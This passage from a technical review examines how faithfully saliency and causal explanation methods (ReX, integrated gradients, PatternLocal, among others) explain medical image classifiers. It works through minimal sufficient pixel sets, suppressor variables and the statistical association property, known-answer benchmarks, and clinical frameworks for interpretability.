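| Necessary: hiding the set changes the answer | {A, C} and {B, C} |
| Complete: both | {A, C} and {B, C} |

{A, C} is complete because C alone keeps the answer, and hiding A and C leaves only B and D, which are not enough to keep it. But the picture would look strange to a radiologist, because A and B affect the answer only in combination and each complete explanation shows just one of them.

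A sufficient set only has to preserve the network's top answer, however far its confidence falls. In one of Kelly and Chockler's photographs, a network identified a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set also produced "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04. The complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and hiding that set changed the answer to "toilet seat". Restoring the original confidence took 82% of the image. Kelly and Chockler therefore let users set a minimum confidence, as a share of the original. A medical user would probably want a high minimum, since a set that lowers the network's confidence in pneumonia from 98% to 51% has left out most of the evidence.

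### Searching for the sets

Checking that a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the network. Checking that it is minimal is much harder, because removing one pixel may change the network's answer and removing a second may restore it. Any smaller subset could therefore be sufficient, and a set of 1,000 pixels has about $10^{301}$ subsets.

Chockler and colleagues prove that this check is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. They take an arbitrary logical formula, treat each of its true-or-false variables as a pixel, and build a classifier that outputs 1 when either the formula is true or every pixel is visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, only the full image gives 1, so the full image is a minimal sufficient set. The converse also holds. A fast way to check explanations would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a given formula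 can be true.

Minimality is hard to check because revealing more of an image can change a classifier's answer. Kelly and Chockler show that a ResNet50 classifies both a photograph and a subset of its pixels as a ladybug, but adding a few more pixels from the photograph to the subset (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another) changes the answer to "newt". If this never happened, researchers could check minimality by removing the pixels one at a time, which would take 1,000 runs for 1,000 pixels.

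Chockler and colleagues' program, ReX, therefore computes an approximate explanation. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on the combinations of visible and masked rectangles. It gives each rectangle a responsibility score and cuts the useful ones into four again. If two rectangles produce the original answer only together, it keeps one visible while cutting up the other. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces score the same. By default, it does this 20 times from different random cuts and averages the scores. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in order of their score until the network gives its original answer again. The resulting set is always sufficient for that answer but may include unnecessary pixels.

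The scoring step, as described in the paper, counts masked rectangles instead of visible ones. This doesn't match the definition of sufficient responsibility and would give C in the toy network a score of 1/2 instead of 1. The paper's example, in which two rectangles are sufficient only together and score 0.5 each, follows the definition.

The number of runs is at most of order $2^s nN$, where $s$ is the number of pieces per cut, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of repetitions. For a 224 by 224 image, with $s=4$ and $N=20$, that is about 16 million runs. In practice, ReX follows only the smallest successful combination at each step and takes about six seconds per image.

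Chockler and colleagues report that ReX's sets average 3% to 5% of the image, which holds for the two CNNs they tested but not for a vision transformer, where the averages were 14% to 22%. They also built sufficient sets from other methods' rankings by adding pixels in the same way. For a ResNet50 on one collection of photographs, the sets covered 3.3% of the image with ReX, 4.9% with Grad-CAM, 6.5% with LIME and 40.6% with integrated gradients.

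### Sufficient whatever the other pixels show

A stricter tradition comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the answer whatever values the other features take. If $v$ is the image, $c$ the answer and $\mathcal N$ the network, the set $\mathcal X$ must satisfy

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal X}(x_i=v_i)\Big]\rightarrow \mathcal N(x)=c$$

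The difference shows up in a network that outputs 1 if C is visible, unless B is visible and A is hidden. On a blank background, {C} is sufficient. But revealing B changes the answer, so {C} guarantees nothing about other backgrounds. Among all the maskings, the smallest set that always works is {A, C}. A set that works against every background also works against a blank one, so it must contain a sufficient pixel set. (The paper by Kelly and Chockler has this inclusion the other way round, which the example contradicts.)

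An abductive explanation has the advantage of not depending on a masking value. However, it must hold for every possible replacement of the remaining pixels, including ones no scanner would produce. Even if only 100 pixels are free to vary, with 256 levels of brightness each, there are more than $10^{240}$ replacements. Logicians have fast methods for special classifiers, such as linear ones, but not for CNNs. The explanations would probably also contain very many pixels, because tiny changes chosen to fool a CNN can often change its answer. Chockler and colleagues object that explanations of images tend to be much less intuitive when they must hold for all values of the remaining pixels.

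Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are the same as causal ones when $\mathcal K$ contains every possible image. They conclude that causal explanations have all the formal properties of logical ones and are also practical to compute. But the proof covers sets that work in every context, while the program that computes explanations tests each candidate in only two images. One shows the candidate on a blank background, and the other is the original with the candidate hidden. In the example above, {C} would pass the program's test for sufficiency.

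Halpern's $\mathcal K$ also allows intermediate choices, such as testing sufficiency on a sample of other patients' scans. That seems closer to what a doctor would want to know, but someone has to choose the sample.

### Brain scans and the masking value

In *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found that ReX explained tumour detection better than the other tools that need no access to the network's internals, and about as well as Grad-CAM. Every tool they tested had limitations. Chockler and colleagues say that LIME does badly on brain MRI because its superpixels have no medical meaning.

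In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended the program to whole scans. They trained a network on MRI scans from 1,236 people, 655 of them stroke patients, and it correctly classified 97% of a held-out test set of 124 people. At each step, the program cuts the scan along two of its three axes, which gives four blocks. Cutting along all three would give eight blocks and up to 256 combinations to test.

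The explanations depended on what filled the masked blocks. With zeros, they closely matched or overlapped the stroke lesion. With patches from a healthy person's scan, the explanations were in a different part of the brain from the lesion. With the average brightness of the stroke patients' scans, the program gave no usable result.

The causal definition doesn't determine which of the first two is correct, because sufficiency is always relative to a masking value. A doctor might well prefer the healthy patches, since they show what distinguishes this scan from a healthy one, but with those patches the explanation was not the lesion. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on a complex set of brain regions, which could lead to new biological insights. The network may instead have learned to tell two data sources apart, because the stroke scans came from one public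 collection and the healthy ones from another. Several COVID-19 classifiers came to rely on shortcuts this way. The researchers aligned all the scans to the same template and rescaled their brightness, but other differences between the collections may have remained. They illustrate their results with a single patient and have not yet done a large-scale evaluation, so we can't tell how often the two fills give different explanations.

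### Are pixels independent?

The image version of the definition assumes that changing one pixel leaves the others unchanged. Chockler and Halpern doubt that this is always true, and give the example of two pixels connected so that turning the first on turns the second off. This has the same structure as the example in which Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's. They conclude that good explanations will have to account for causal connections between pixels, which they say no current method does.

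Two years later, Chockler and colleagues argued that independence accurately describes images. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because they show the same object, but covering one does not change the next. They pointed out that even putting a real object in front of the subject leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

This is right for the network, because its input is a grid of numbers and a program can change any of them separately. The argument about real objects is weaker for medical scans, because a metal implant can cause streaks across a whole CT slice. Disease also affects many pixels at once. A large pleural effusion whitens the lower lung and hides the edge of the diaphragm, so an image with only one of these changes may not correspond to any patient. The causal definition therefore explains how the network responds to numbers, but predicting what would happen if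 the patient's lung were different requires another model.

### Which set should a radiologist see?

Many images have several sufficient sets. Chockler and Halpern suggest that in a photograph of a cat, the ears and nose might be one such set, and the tail and hind paws another. They accept each set as an explanation, and criticise an earlier adaptation of Halpern's definition by Mothilal and colleagues that accepts only the combination of all the sets.

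This position is reasonable as logic but creates a problem for anyone checking a diagnosis. Suppose C is a lung opacity, and A and B are a metal token and a dark border that appear only on one hospital's X-rays. A program that shows the most responsible set would show C, and the radiologist would be satisfied. But the network would also diagnose pneumonia in a patient with clear lungs if the token and the border appeared on the X-ray. ReX can also search for further sets, which is the better option for anyone looking for shortcuts.

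The sets can also be too small to interpret. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 networks and 1,000 photographs. The average set covered 5% to 25% of the image, depending on the network, and larger networks tended to have smaller sets. Sets for wrong answers were larger than sets for right ones. For a photograph of a seashell, one network's set was in a completely different part of the image from the others'.

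Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid calling these sets explanations, because it is not obvious that they would explain anything to a person. They also acknowledge that almost every masked image is unlike the images the networks were trained on. A small set may mean that a network recognises the object from a few distinctive details, or that it gives confident-looking answers to fragments. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets of the largest networks may be a sign of overfitting. Size is therefore a doubtful measure of quality, although Chockler and colleagues use it to compare explanation tools. A smaller set contains fewer pixels that the network doesn't need, but a radiologist may need some of those pixels to recognise the anatomy.

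### Explaining "no tumour"

Most people screened for a disease don't have it, so the network's answer that needs explaining is often negative. Chockler and Halpern claim that Halpern's definition can handle negative answers essentially unchanged. For a set of pixels to explain "no tumour", their values must make that answer very likely, and at least one of them would have to change, perhaps along with others, to turn the answer into "tumour".

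Because tumours are rare, almost any pixel would pass the first part of this test. In a random sample of people, "no tumour" is nearly always right, whatever the pixel's value. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest using probabilities from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

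They also propose a simpler version for cases where the minimum size of a tumour is known. A net of tumour-free pixels, spaced closely enough, leaves no room for a tumour. If the smallest tumour is a disc 10 pixels across, a pixel wherever every seventh row and every seventh column cross is enough. On a 224 by 224 image, the net has 1,024 pixels, or 2% of the image. The net would be a valid argument that there is no tumour, but it would look the same for every healthy patient and wouldn't show how the network reached its answer.

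The simplified definition that ReX uses can't handle negative answers even in principle if the network also outputs "no tumour" for a blank image. The explanation is then the empty set, because no pixels are needed to keep the answer, as Chockler and colleagues acknowledge. Heat maps have a similar difficulty. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), they highlighted the corners and border of images in which the network had found no nodule.

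*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) offers a definition of such explanations and a program, nito, to produce them. Nito prepares a template in advance from the network and the dataset, then projects it onto the patient's scan. This is fast, but most of the explanation is fixed before the program receives the scan.

### Changing a scan until the answer changes

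In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) consider masking less informative when the network finds no tumour, because masking works by locating the tumour. They instead ask what would have to change in the image for the network to find disease. This is consistent with Chockler and Halpern's definition, which allows pixels to be changed to other values as well as masked.

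Their method starts with a scan that the network classifies as healthy and finds the most similar scan that it classifies as diseased. It collects the brightness values of the pixels in the explanation that ReX has already computed for the diseased scan. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the same position as that explanation, and changes the pixels inside it step by step towards those values. If the classification doesn't change before the scan becomes too different from the original, the method tries a larger rectangle. DeGrave and colleagues used generative models to audit skin cancer classifiers, but this method doesn't need a second network, whose biases might affect the result.

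Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin images, including some in which the network had missed the disease. With complete explanations, the method changed the network's answer for 85% of the brain slices while staying within 0.2 of a perfect structural similarity (SSIM) score, and for 67% of the skin images within a limit of 0.21. Two generative methods usually changed the scans much more. When larger changes were allowed, they succeeded on more of the skin images than this method did. So did pasting in the other patient's explanation, which could replace the whole mole.

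The edited scans don't have to look like real disease. Kelly and colleagues argue that an auditor should know if a medically meaningless change turns "healthy" into "tumour". But the method sorts the collected brightness values and discards their arrangement, so it mainly tests how the network responds to brightness in one place. It is less suited to showing that the network relies on an irregular border. The method also needs a varied collection of diseased scans to take values from. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians would find the edited scans useful.

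## Must an important pixel be related to the disease?

A pixel can help cause a network's answer even if it is unrelated to the disease. Suppose a hospital's X-rays vary in exposure, so some are brighter overall. A bright patch in the lung could then be due to pneumonia or just the exposure. A network can distinguish the two by comparing the lung with the shoulder, whose brightness varies with the exposure but not with the disease. Covering the shoulder would change some of the network's answers, so a causal explanation could include it. But a radiologist who saw the shoulder highlighted would probably suspect a shortcut and distrust the network, even though the comparison is sensible.

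The shoulder here is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. A shortcut such as a chest drain is different because it does predict the label in the training data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can use a patient's reading better if it also has their age. They argue that popular explanation methods mark suppressors as important, and that people then draw conclusions the methods can't support.

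### How an unrelated feature gets the larger weight

Their main example has two features. Let $Z$ be 1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a healthy one, with both equally common. The classifier receives

$$x_1 = Z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. In the X-ray example, $x_1$ would be the brightness of the lung and $x_2$ the brightness of the shoulder, both measured from their averages.

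The noise has the same distribution in both groups of patients, so the best possible classifier is linear. It computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and diagnoses the disease if the result is positive. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can set $w_1 = 1$. The score is then $Z$ plus the noise $\eta_1 + w_2\eta_2$, which has the variance

$$0.8 + 2w_2(0.8)\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} + 0.5w_2^2 = 0.8 + 1.012w_2 + 0.5w_2^2$$

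This is smallest at $w_2 = -1.012$. Scaling both weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives 0.70 for $x_1$ and −0.71 for $x_2$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general formula. With standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, it is

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\frac{cs_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (cs_1/s_2)^2}}$$

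(XAI is short for explainable AI.)

A classifier that used only $x_2$ would be right half the time. One that used only $x_1$ would be right 86.8% of the time, and one that used both, 96.9%. Yet in the classifier that uses both, $x_2$ has a slightly larger weight than $x_1$, even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the class. If the variances were 1 and 0.15 and the correlation −0.8, the weight of $x_2$ would be about twice that of $x_1$.

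A patient with pneumonia might have a dark film with $x_1 = -0.2$ and $x_2 = -1$, meaning that the lung is slightly darker than average and the shoulder is much darker. The score is 0.70 × (−0.2) + (−0.71) × (−1) = −0.14 + 0.71 = 0.57, so the classifier correctly diagnoses pneumonia. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assign −0.14 to the lung and 0.71 to the shoulder. On a heat map, the lung would be blue and the shoulder red.

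### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want a rule that excludes the red shoulder. The statistical association property (SAP) requires that a method mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the importance of feature $x_j$, $y$ is the target, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The rule doesn't require a method to mark every associated feature, so a blank map would pass. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe the SAP as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

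Haufe and colleagues list many methods that break the rule on the two-feature example, including the gradient, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values, SHAP and counterfactuals. They also list permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions become, and partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weights, and LIME approximately recovers them. The proofs don't cover Grad-CAM, since a linear classifier with two inputs has no feature maps.

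Wilming and colleagues found a few methods that give $x_2$ exactly 0, all of which use the correlations in the training data. One version of SHAP also uses these correlations, filling in missing features based on the visible ones, but it still gives $x_2$ a nonzero score because $x_2$ changes the expected output once $x_1$ is known, and Shapley values include that change.

### Why deletion tests and simple models don't help

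A map that marks the shoulder does well on a deletion test. Replacing the shoulder value of the patient above with the average, 0, lowers the score from 0.57 to −0.14 and changes the diagnosis to "healthy". Over all patients, accuracy drops from 96.9% to 86.8%. Retraining, as in ROAR, does not change this result, because 86.8% is the best that any classifier can do with the lung alone. Haufe and colleagues conclude that deletion tests, like the methods they are supposed to check, treat features as if they could vary independently, although in real films the lung and the shoulder get darker together.

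Models that people consider interpretable by design have the same problem. The model in this example consists of just two numbers, and a doctor might easily take the −0.71 to mean that a dark shoulder is a sign of pneumonia. The same weights would mean something quite different if the features were uncorrelated, because the classifier would be adding up separate pieces of evidence. Haufe and colleagues point out that a penalty for using many features doesn't solve this, since the best model may need the suppressor. They grant that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate.

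### Images with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct map for a real scan, so Haufe and his collaborators have built synthetic images whose correct map is known. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. Correlated noise covered the whole image.

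They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest, and used AUROC to measure how well each map separated the signal's pixels from the others. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, not far above chance, while SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, an earlier method of Haufe's, was among the methods that came close to 1. LRP and permutation importance gave less importance to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right, which contained only the distractor.

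The benchmark favours Pattern by design, because the correct answer is the signal's pattern, which Pattern estimates. A supporter of gradient maps could object that the gradient equals a linear classifier's weights exactly and is marked down for it. The scores therefore measure how well a method avoids suppressors, not how faithful it is to the classifier.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to nonlinear networks. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on 64 by 64 backgrounds, with 40,000 images for each version of the task, and tested 16 methods on three kinds of model, including a CNN. In some versions they smoothed the background noise, so pixels outside the shapes carried information about the noise within the shapes. The methods were often no better than random maps or edge detectors.

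One of their tasks also shows a limitation of the SAP. Every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match in brightness. Any single pixel of the T is bright in half the images of each class, so by itself it is statistically independent of the class. Read literally, the SAP does not allow a map to mark any pixel, even those of the shapes that define the classes.

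Clark and colleagues mistakenly state that their correct answer agrees with the statistical definition on this task. In practice, they avoid the problem by also counting features that are associated with the target "by construction". That works for artificial images but not for real scans, where nobody has a record of the construction. The SAP could miss two signs that indicate a disease only in combination, so it needs a version for groups of features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and leave it to future work.

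### Pattern and PatternLocal

Pattern replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output:

$$a_j = \text{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

In the two-feature example, $x_1$ has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and its covariance with $x_2$ is 0.506. This gives

$$a_1 = 0.703(1.8) - 0.711(0.506) = 0.91, \qquad a_2 = 0.703(0.506) - 0.711(0.5) = 0$$

Pattern does not mark the shoulder because the classifier has removed the exposure from its output, so the output no longer varies with the shoulder. This requires the classifier to have the best weights. If training had stopped with a weight of −0.5 on the shoulder, the covariance between the shoulder and the output would be 0.11, and Pattern would mark the shoulder too.

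Pattern can also make the opposite error and mark a feature that the classifier does not use. Suppose a third feature, such as a chest drain, equals $Z$ plus its own noise, and the classifier does not use it. Its covariance with the output is still 0.70, so Pattern marks it. Li and Ting's DFAX, which compares images by predicted class, has the same weakness.

Pattern produces one map for a whole dataset. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts it to single images and more complicated networks. The method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the image being explained, as LIME does. It then applies this model to real training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the image being explained. Finally, it takes the weighted covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, and divides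 it by the sum of the output's variance and a constant that keeps the result stable.

The method needs access to the training data, and enough of that data must resemble the image. It also assumes that a given region means the same thing in every image. Gjølbye and colleagues expect this to hold in medical imaging, where the views are standardised.

There is a proof, on a small example with three features, that PatternLocal gives the suppressor a value of 0, supposedly for any way of weighting the images that depends only on distance. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting the images changes the covariances. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated and the method returns the linear model's original weights. Suppose those weights are 1, 0 and −1, all the underlying signals have a variance of 1, and the weighting is a bell curve with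 a standard deviation of 1. PatternLocal's values are then in the ratio 5 : 1 : −2. The value of the suppressor, which is the third feature, is smaller relative to the first feature's than it was in the original weights, but it isn't 0. It reaches 0 only when the neighbourhood is so wide that the explanation is no longer local.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, made the known-answer test more like a medical task. They added three to five artificial lesions to each of thousands of MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions looked like white matter hyperintensities, which are bright spots associated with ageing, and a CNN classified each slice by whether its lesions were round or irregular. They measured the roundness of a lesion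 with area $A$ and perimeter $p$ as $4\pi A/p^2$, which is 1 for a circle. Round lesions scored above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

The brain shows through the lesions, so the tissue around a lesion could act as a suppressor, although the study didn't check whether it did. Like Cedro and Chlebus's main score, the study's score was the share of the map's top-ranked pixels that lay inside the lesions.

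Most of the networks were more than 90% accurate, and the comparison included only slices that they all classified correctly. Even so, the maps for individual slices ranged from very good to very poor. The networks had first learned another task, either recognising objects in photographs or telling male from female brains. Those that started with photographs were more accurate. But among networks of similar accuracy, those that started with brain scans had better maps with every method, so the most accurate network does not necessarily have the best maps.

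Gjølbye and colleagues later used 7,500 smaller slices of this kind to test PatternLocal on a different CNN. The table shows the average share of a map's importance that fell outside the lesions, first for the whole map and then for only the parts with the highest importance.

| Method | Whole map | Values above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 89.4% | 53.8% |
| GradientSHAP | 89.8% | 55.4% |
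| Gradient | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Edge detector (Sobel) | 95.0% | 100% |
| PatternLocal | 96.9% | 82.7% |
| LIME | 97.1% | 97.6% |

Every method did poorly, though perhaps not quite as poorly as it appears. A network may need the pixels just outside a lesion's edge to judge whether the lesion is round, but the score counts those pixels as errors.

PatternLocal did worse than an edge detector when the whole map was scored, and worse than integrated gradients on both measures. It came first only when the comparison was limited to the hottest parts of each map and scored by how far the importance would have to move to reach the lesions (0.102, against 0.158 for GradientSHAP; lower is better). Its hottest regions were therefore close to the lesions but spread well beyond them, partly because it marked whole superpixels. The gradient-based methods were less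 consistent, and their hottest pixels were in the right place only about half the time.

Most of the paper's results on the T and L shapes fit its conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks, but these results don't. Gjølbye and colleagues adjusted the settings of PatternLocal, LIME and two of the gradient-based methods by comparing each method's maps with the correct answers on a separate set of images. A hospital couldn't do this, because it has no correct answers to compare with. Haufe co-authored all these benchmarks and PatternLocal, so tests by other groups would be especially useful.

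### True to the model or true to the data?

The obvious objection to the SAP is that the classifier does use the shoulder. A map that marks it is right about the classifier, and the SAP answers a question about the data instead. Chen and colleagues put the choice in the title of a 2020 paper on Shapley values, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

A developer may have good reason to care about the shoulder. Suppose the hospital buys a new machine, and the brightness of the shoulder no longer varies with that of the lung. The classifier still subtracts the shoulder, which now only adds noise, so its accuracy falls from 96.9% to about 81%, below the 86.8% it would have reached by ignoring the shoulder. The developer could not have seen this weakness in a map that satisfied the SAP, because the shoulder would not have been marked as important.

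Wilming and colleagues accept that finding the features that influence a model can help with debugging, but they argue that people also use the maps to draw conclusions about the disease. They describe a physiological marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease equally common in both. A good model takes the patient's sex into account, and a clinician who sees "sex" marked as important may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. Similarly, researchers usually take a highlighted brain region to be a correlate of the disease, or even a cause.

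This reply is convincing when the purpose is to discover new signs of disease, or when a radiologist compares the map with medical knowledge, since a suppressor could lead the radiologist to reject a good network. But Haufe and colleagues call the SAP necessary for all the purposes they discuss, including model diagnostics. Their own paper has a counterexample, in which a developer wants to find every feature a model uses in order to remove the rest, and leaving out the suppressors would be an error.

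Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by marking only features that influence the model and are also associated with the target. This would remove the shoulder, but it would keep a chest drain that the network relies on:

| Feature | Does the network's output depend on it? | Is it associated with the disease? |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity in the lung | Yes | Yes |
| Shoulder, used to correct for exposure | Yes | No |
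| Chest drain that the network relies on | Yes | Yes |
| Chest drain that the network ignores | No | Yes |

Showing the two answers separately would be better, because the developer could still see that the network depends on the shoulder. But even with both answers, the developer can't distinguish the opacity from the drain without knowing that the disease produces the opacity, while doctors insert the drain as a treatment.

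### Six steps for defining an explanation

Haufe and colleagues trace these problems to the order in which researchers work. Researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, so the algorithm ends up defining the problem it is supposed to solve. They propose the reverse order:

1. Find out what the people who will use the explanation need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem with stated requirements.
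3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with known answers.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Their example of partial success is work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse, which means finding the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would reverse a model's decision, such as the refusal of a loan. Defining the problem formally allowed Karimi and colleagues to prove that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of how the features affect one another. Observational data can't provide that knowledge, so they developed methods that need only part of it.

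The SAP is a start on the second step for heat maps, but it is only one requirement and does not cover features that matter in combination. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can show that a formal problem matches what a radiologist wanted to know. They leave that to agreement between the disciplines involved.

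## What do clinical frameworks and regulators mean by an explanation?

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start by finding out what the users of an explanation need to know. Several definitions do start there, and require an explanation to work for a particular person with a particular task. A saliency map could therefore satisfy every axiom and still not work for its user.

### Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim

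In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that "interpretability" is not a single property, because people who ask for it want different things. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) lists the goals he identified: trust, causality, informativeness, transferability, and fair and ethical decisions. All of them come from a mismatch between the training objective, usually predictive accuracy, and what matters once people use the model.

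Lipton distinguished transparent models from post hoc explanations. A model can be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because the training algorithm is well understood. A CNN fails at least the first two criteria. Heat maps are post hoc explanations. Lipton did not reject these, since people also explain many of their own decisions after the fact. But he warned that a method designed to satisfy its audience may produce explanations that are convincing and wrong.

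Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They concede that there is no settled formal definition of "explain", and concentrate on how to evaluate explanations. They propose three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task. Radiologists might read real cases with and without the heat map.
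- **Human-grounded:** people, often not experts, do a simplified task, such as predicting the network's output from the map.
- **Functionally grounded:** a formal score stands in for human judgement, and no people take part.

Deletion areas, randomisation tests and overlap with an outline are all functionally grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most suitable once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation being scored, though they also accept it for immature methods or where such experiments would be unethical. Research on heat maps has mostly skipped this validation, producing dozens of formal scores but few experiments to show that a better score helps anyone.

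A map can pass an application-grounded evaluation by improving performance on the task, even if it explains nothing about the network. Qiu's map of unusual patches, for example, is made without the diagnostic network, but it might help a radiologist find disease and would then pass. Application-grounded evaluation therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that some systems, such as machines that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation because the problem is well studied and people trust the results. An explanation is useful when the problem is incompletely specified, because high accuracy then doesn't guarantee that the system is safe or fair.

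### Evidence plus an interpretation

The most formal of the medical proposals comes from Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*. They split an explanation into two parts. Evidence is objective information taken from the model, such as a gradient. An interpretation gives that information a meaning, and the result must answer a "why" question that the user has asked. For a model $M$ with input $x$ and prediction $\hat y$,

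$$e = \xi(x, \hat y, M), \qquad E = g(e, x, \hat y, M)$$

where $\xi$ is the calculation that extracts the evidence $e$, and $g$ is the interpretation that turns it into the explanation $E$.

This split shows where a heat map goes wrong. In the toy network with four regions, occlusion gives every region a score of 0. The scores correctly show that hiding any one region alone would not change the output, but the interpretation "the network did not use this region" is false for A, B and C. Similarly, Grad-CAM's gradients and feature maps are accurate evidence, but Draelos and Carin refuted, for some networks, the claim that the brightest cells produced the score.

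Rizzo and colleagues also propose a way to score faithfulness. They treat the model as a chain of steps, such as the layers of a CNN. For each step $i$ that the evidence bears on, $\epsilon_i$ is how much of the step the evidence can explain, and $\phi_i$ is how accurately the interpretation describes what the step does. One possible total is

$$\Phi = \sum_i \epsilon_i \phi_i$$

If the evidence bears on two steps, with $\epsilon$ values of 0.1 and 0.3 and $\phi$ values of 0.9 and 0.5, the total is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.24$.

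But nobody can calculate this for a real heat map yet. Rizzo and colleagues define $\phi_i$ as "the extent to which" an interpretation is accurate, but give no procedure for measuring it. In their case study of Grad-CAM, they cite a masking test by Grad-CAM's developers instead of computing $\Phi$. The meaning of $\epsilon$ also changes from method to method. For Grad-CAM it depends on the share of the network's parameters analysed, while for SHAP it is the share of possible altered inputs tried, so totals for the two methods would not be comparable. The share of parameters is also a poor measure, since the last layer of a diagnostic ResNet may hold well under 1% of the weights even though the whole score passes through it.

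They use "plausibility" for how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of the model, and they would measure it with user studies. The IoU between a saliency map and a radiologist's outline of the disease does not measure plausibility in this sense.

### Five things a doctor might want to know

Wang and colleagues deliberately avoid starting from existing methods, because that would limit the definition to what is currently feasible. They start from clinical tasks and arrive at five elements of interpretability:

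- **Localizability:** where are the features that drive the prediction?
- **Visual recognizability:** what do those features look like, for example in brightness or texture?
- **Physical attribution:** what do they correspond to in the body, such as a size, a density or a named clinical sign?
- **Model transparency:** how does the model produce its output?
- **Actionability:** what should someone do next, either to the model or for the patient?

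These are definitions in words, with no formula or test attached. They match saliency maps to only one element, localizability.

The elements a tool needs depend on its job. For software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and sends suspicious cases to a specialist, Wang and colleagues consider localizability the most important element and suggest saliency maps. For breast cancer detection, they also want recognizability and physical attribution, because radiologists describe tumours using the standard signs in BI-RADS. A saliency map would meet only part of that need, so they suggest adding measured features such as shape and texture.

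The guide defines localizability in terms of the features that drive the prediction, so a map provides it only if the map is faithful. The recommendation for retinal screening is therefore premature, because the guide goes from this element to a method without a step for checking faithfulness.

Other guidelines are less specific. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) makes explainability one of six principles for medical imaging AI, along with fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. It suggests that explainability could help identify why a particular output is unfair. Identifying the reason would usually require comparing groups of patients, which isn't possible with a single patient's heat map.

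### When is an explanation necessary?

Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues (2024), in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI*, try to put numbers on the idea that some systems need no explanation. Their main criterion is how much human experts disagree about the task. They measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

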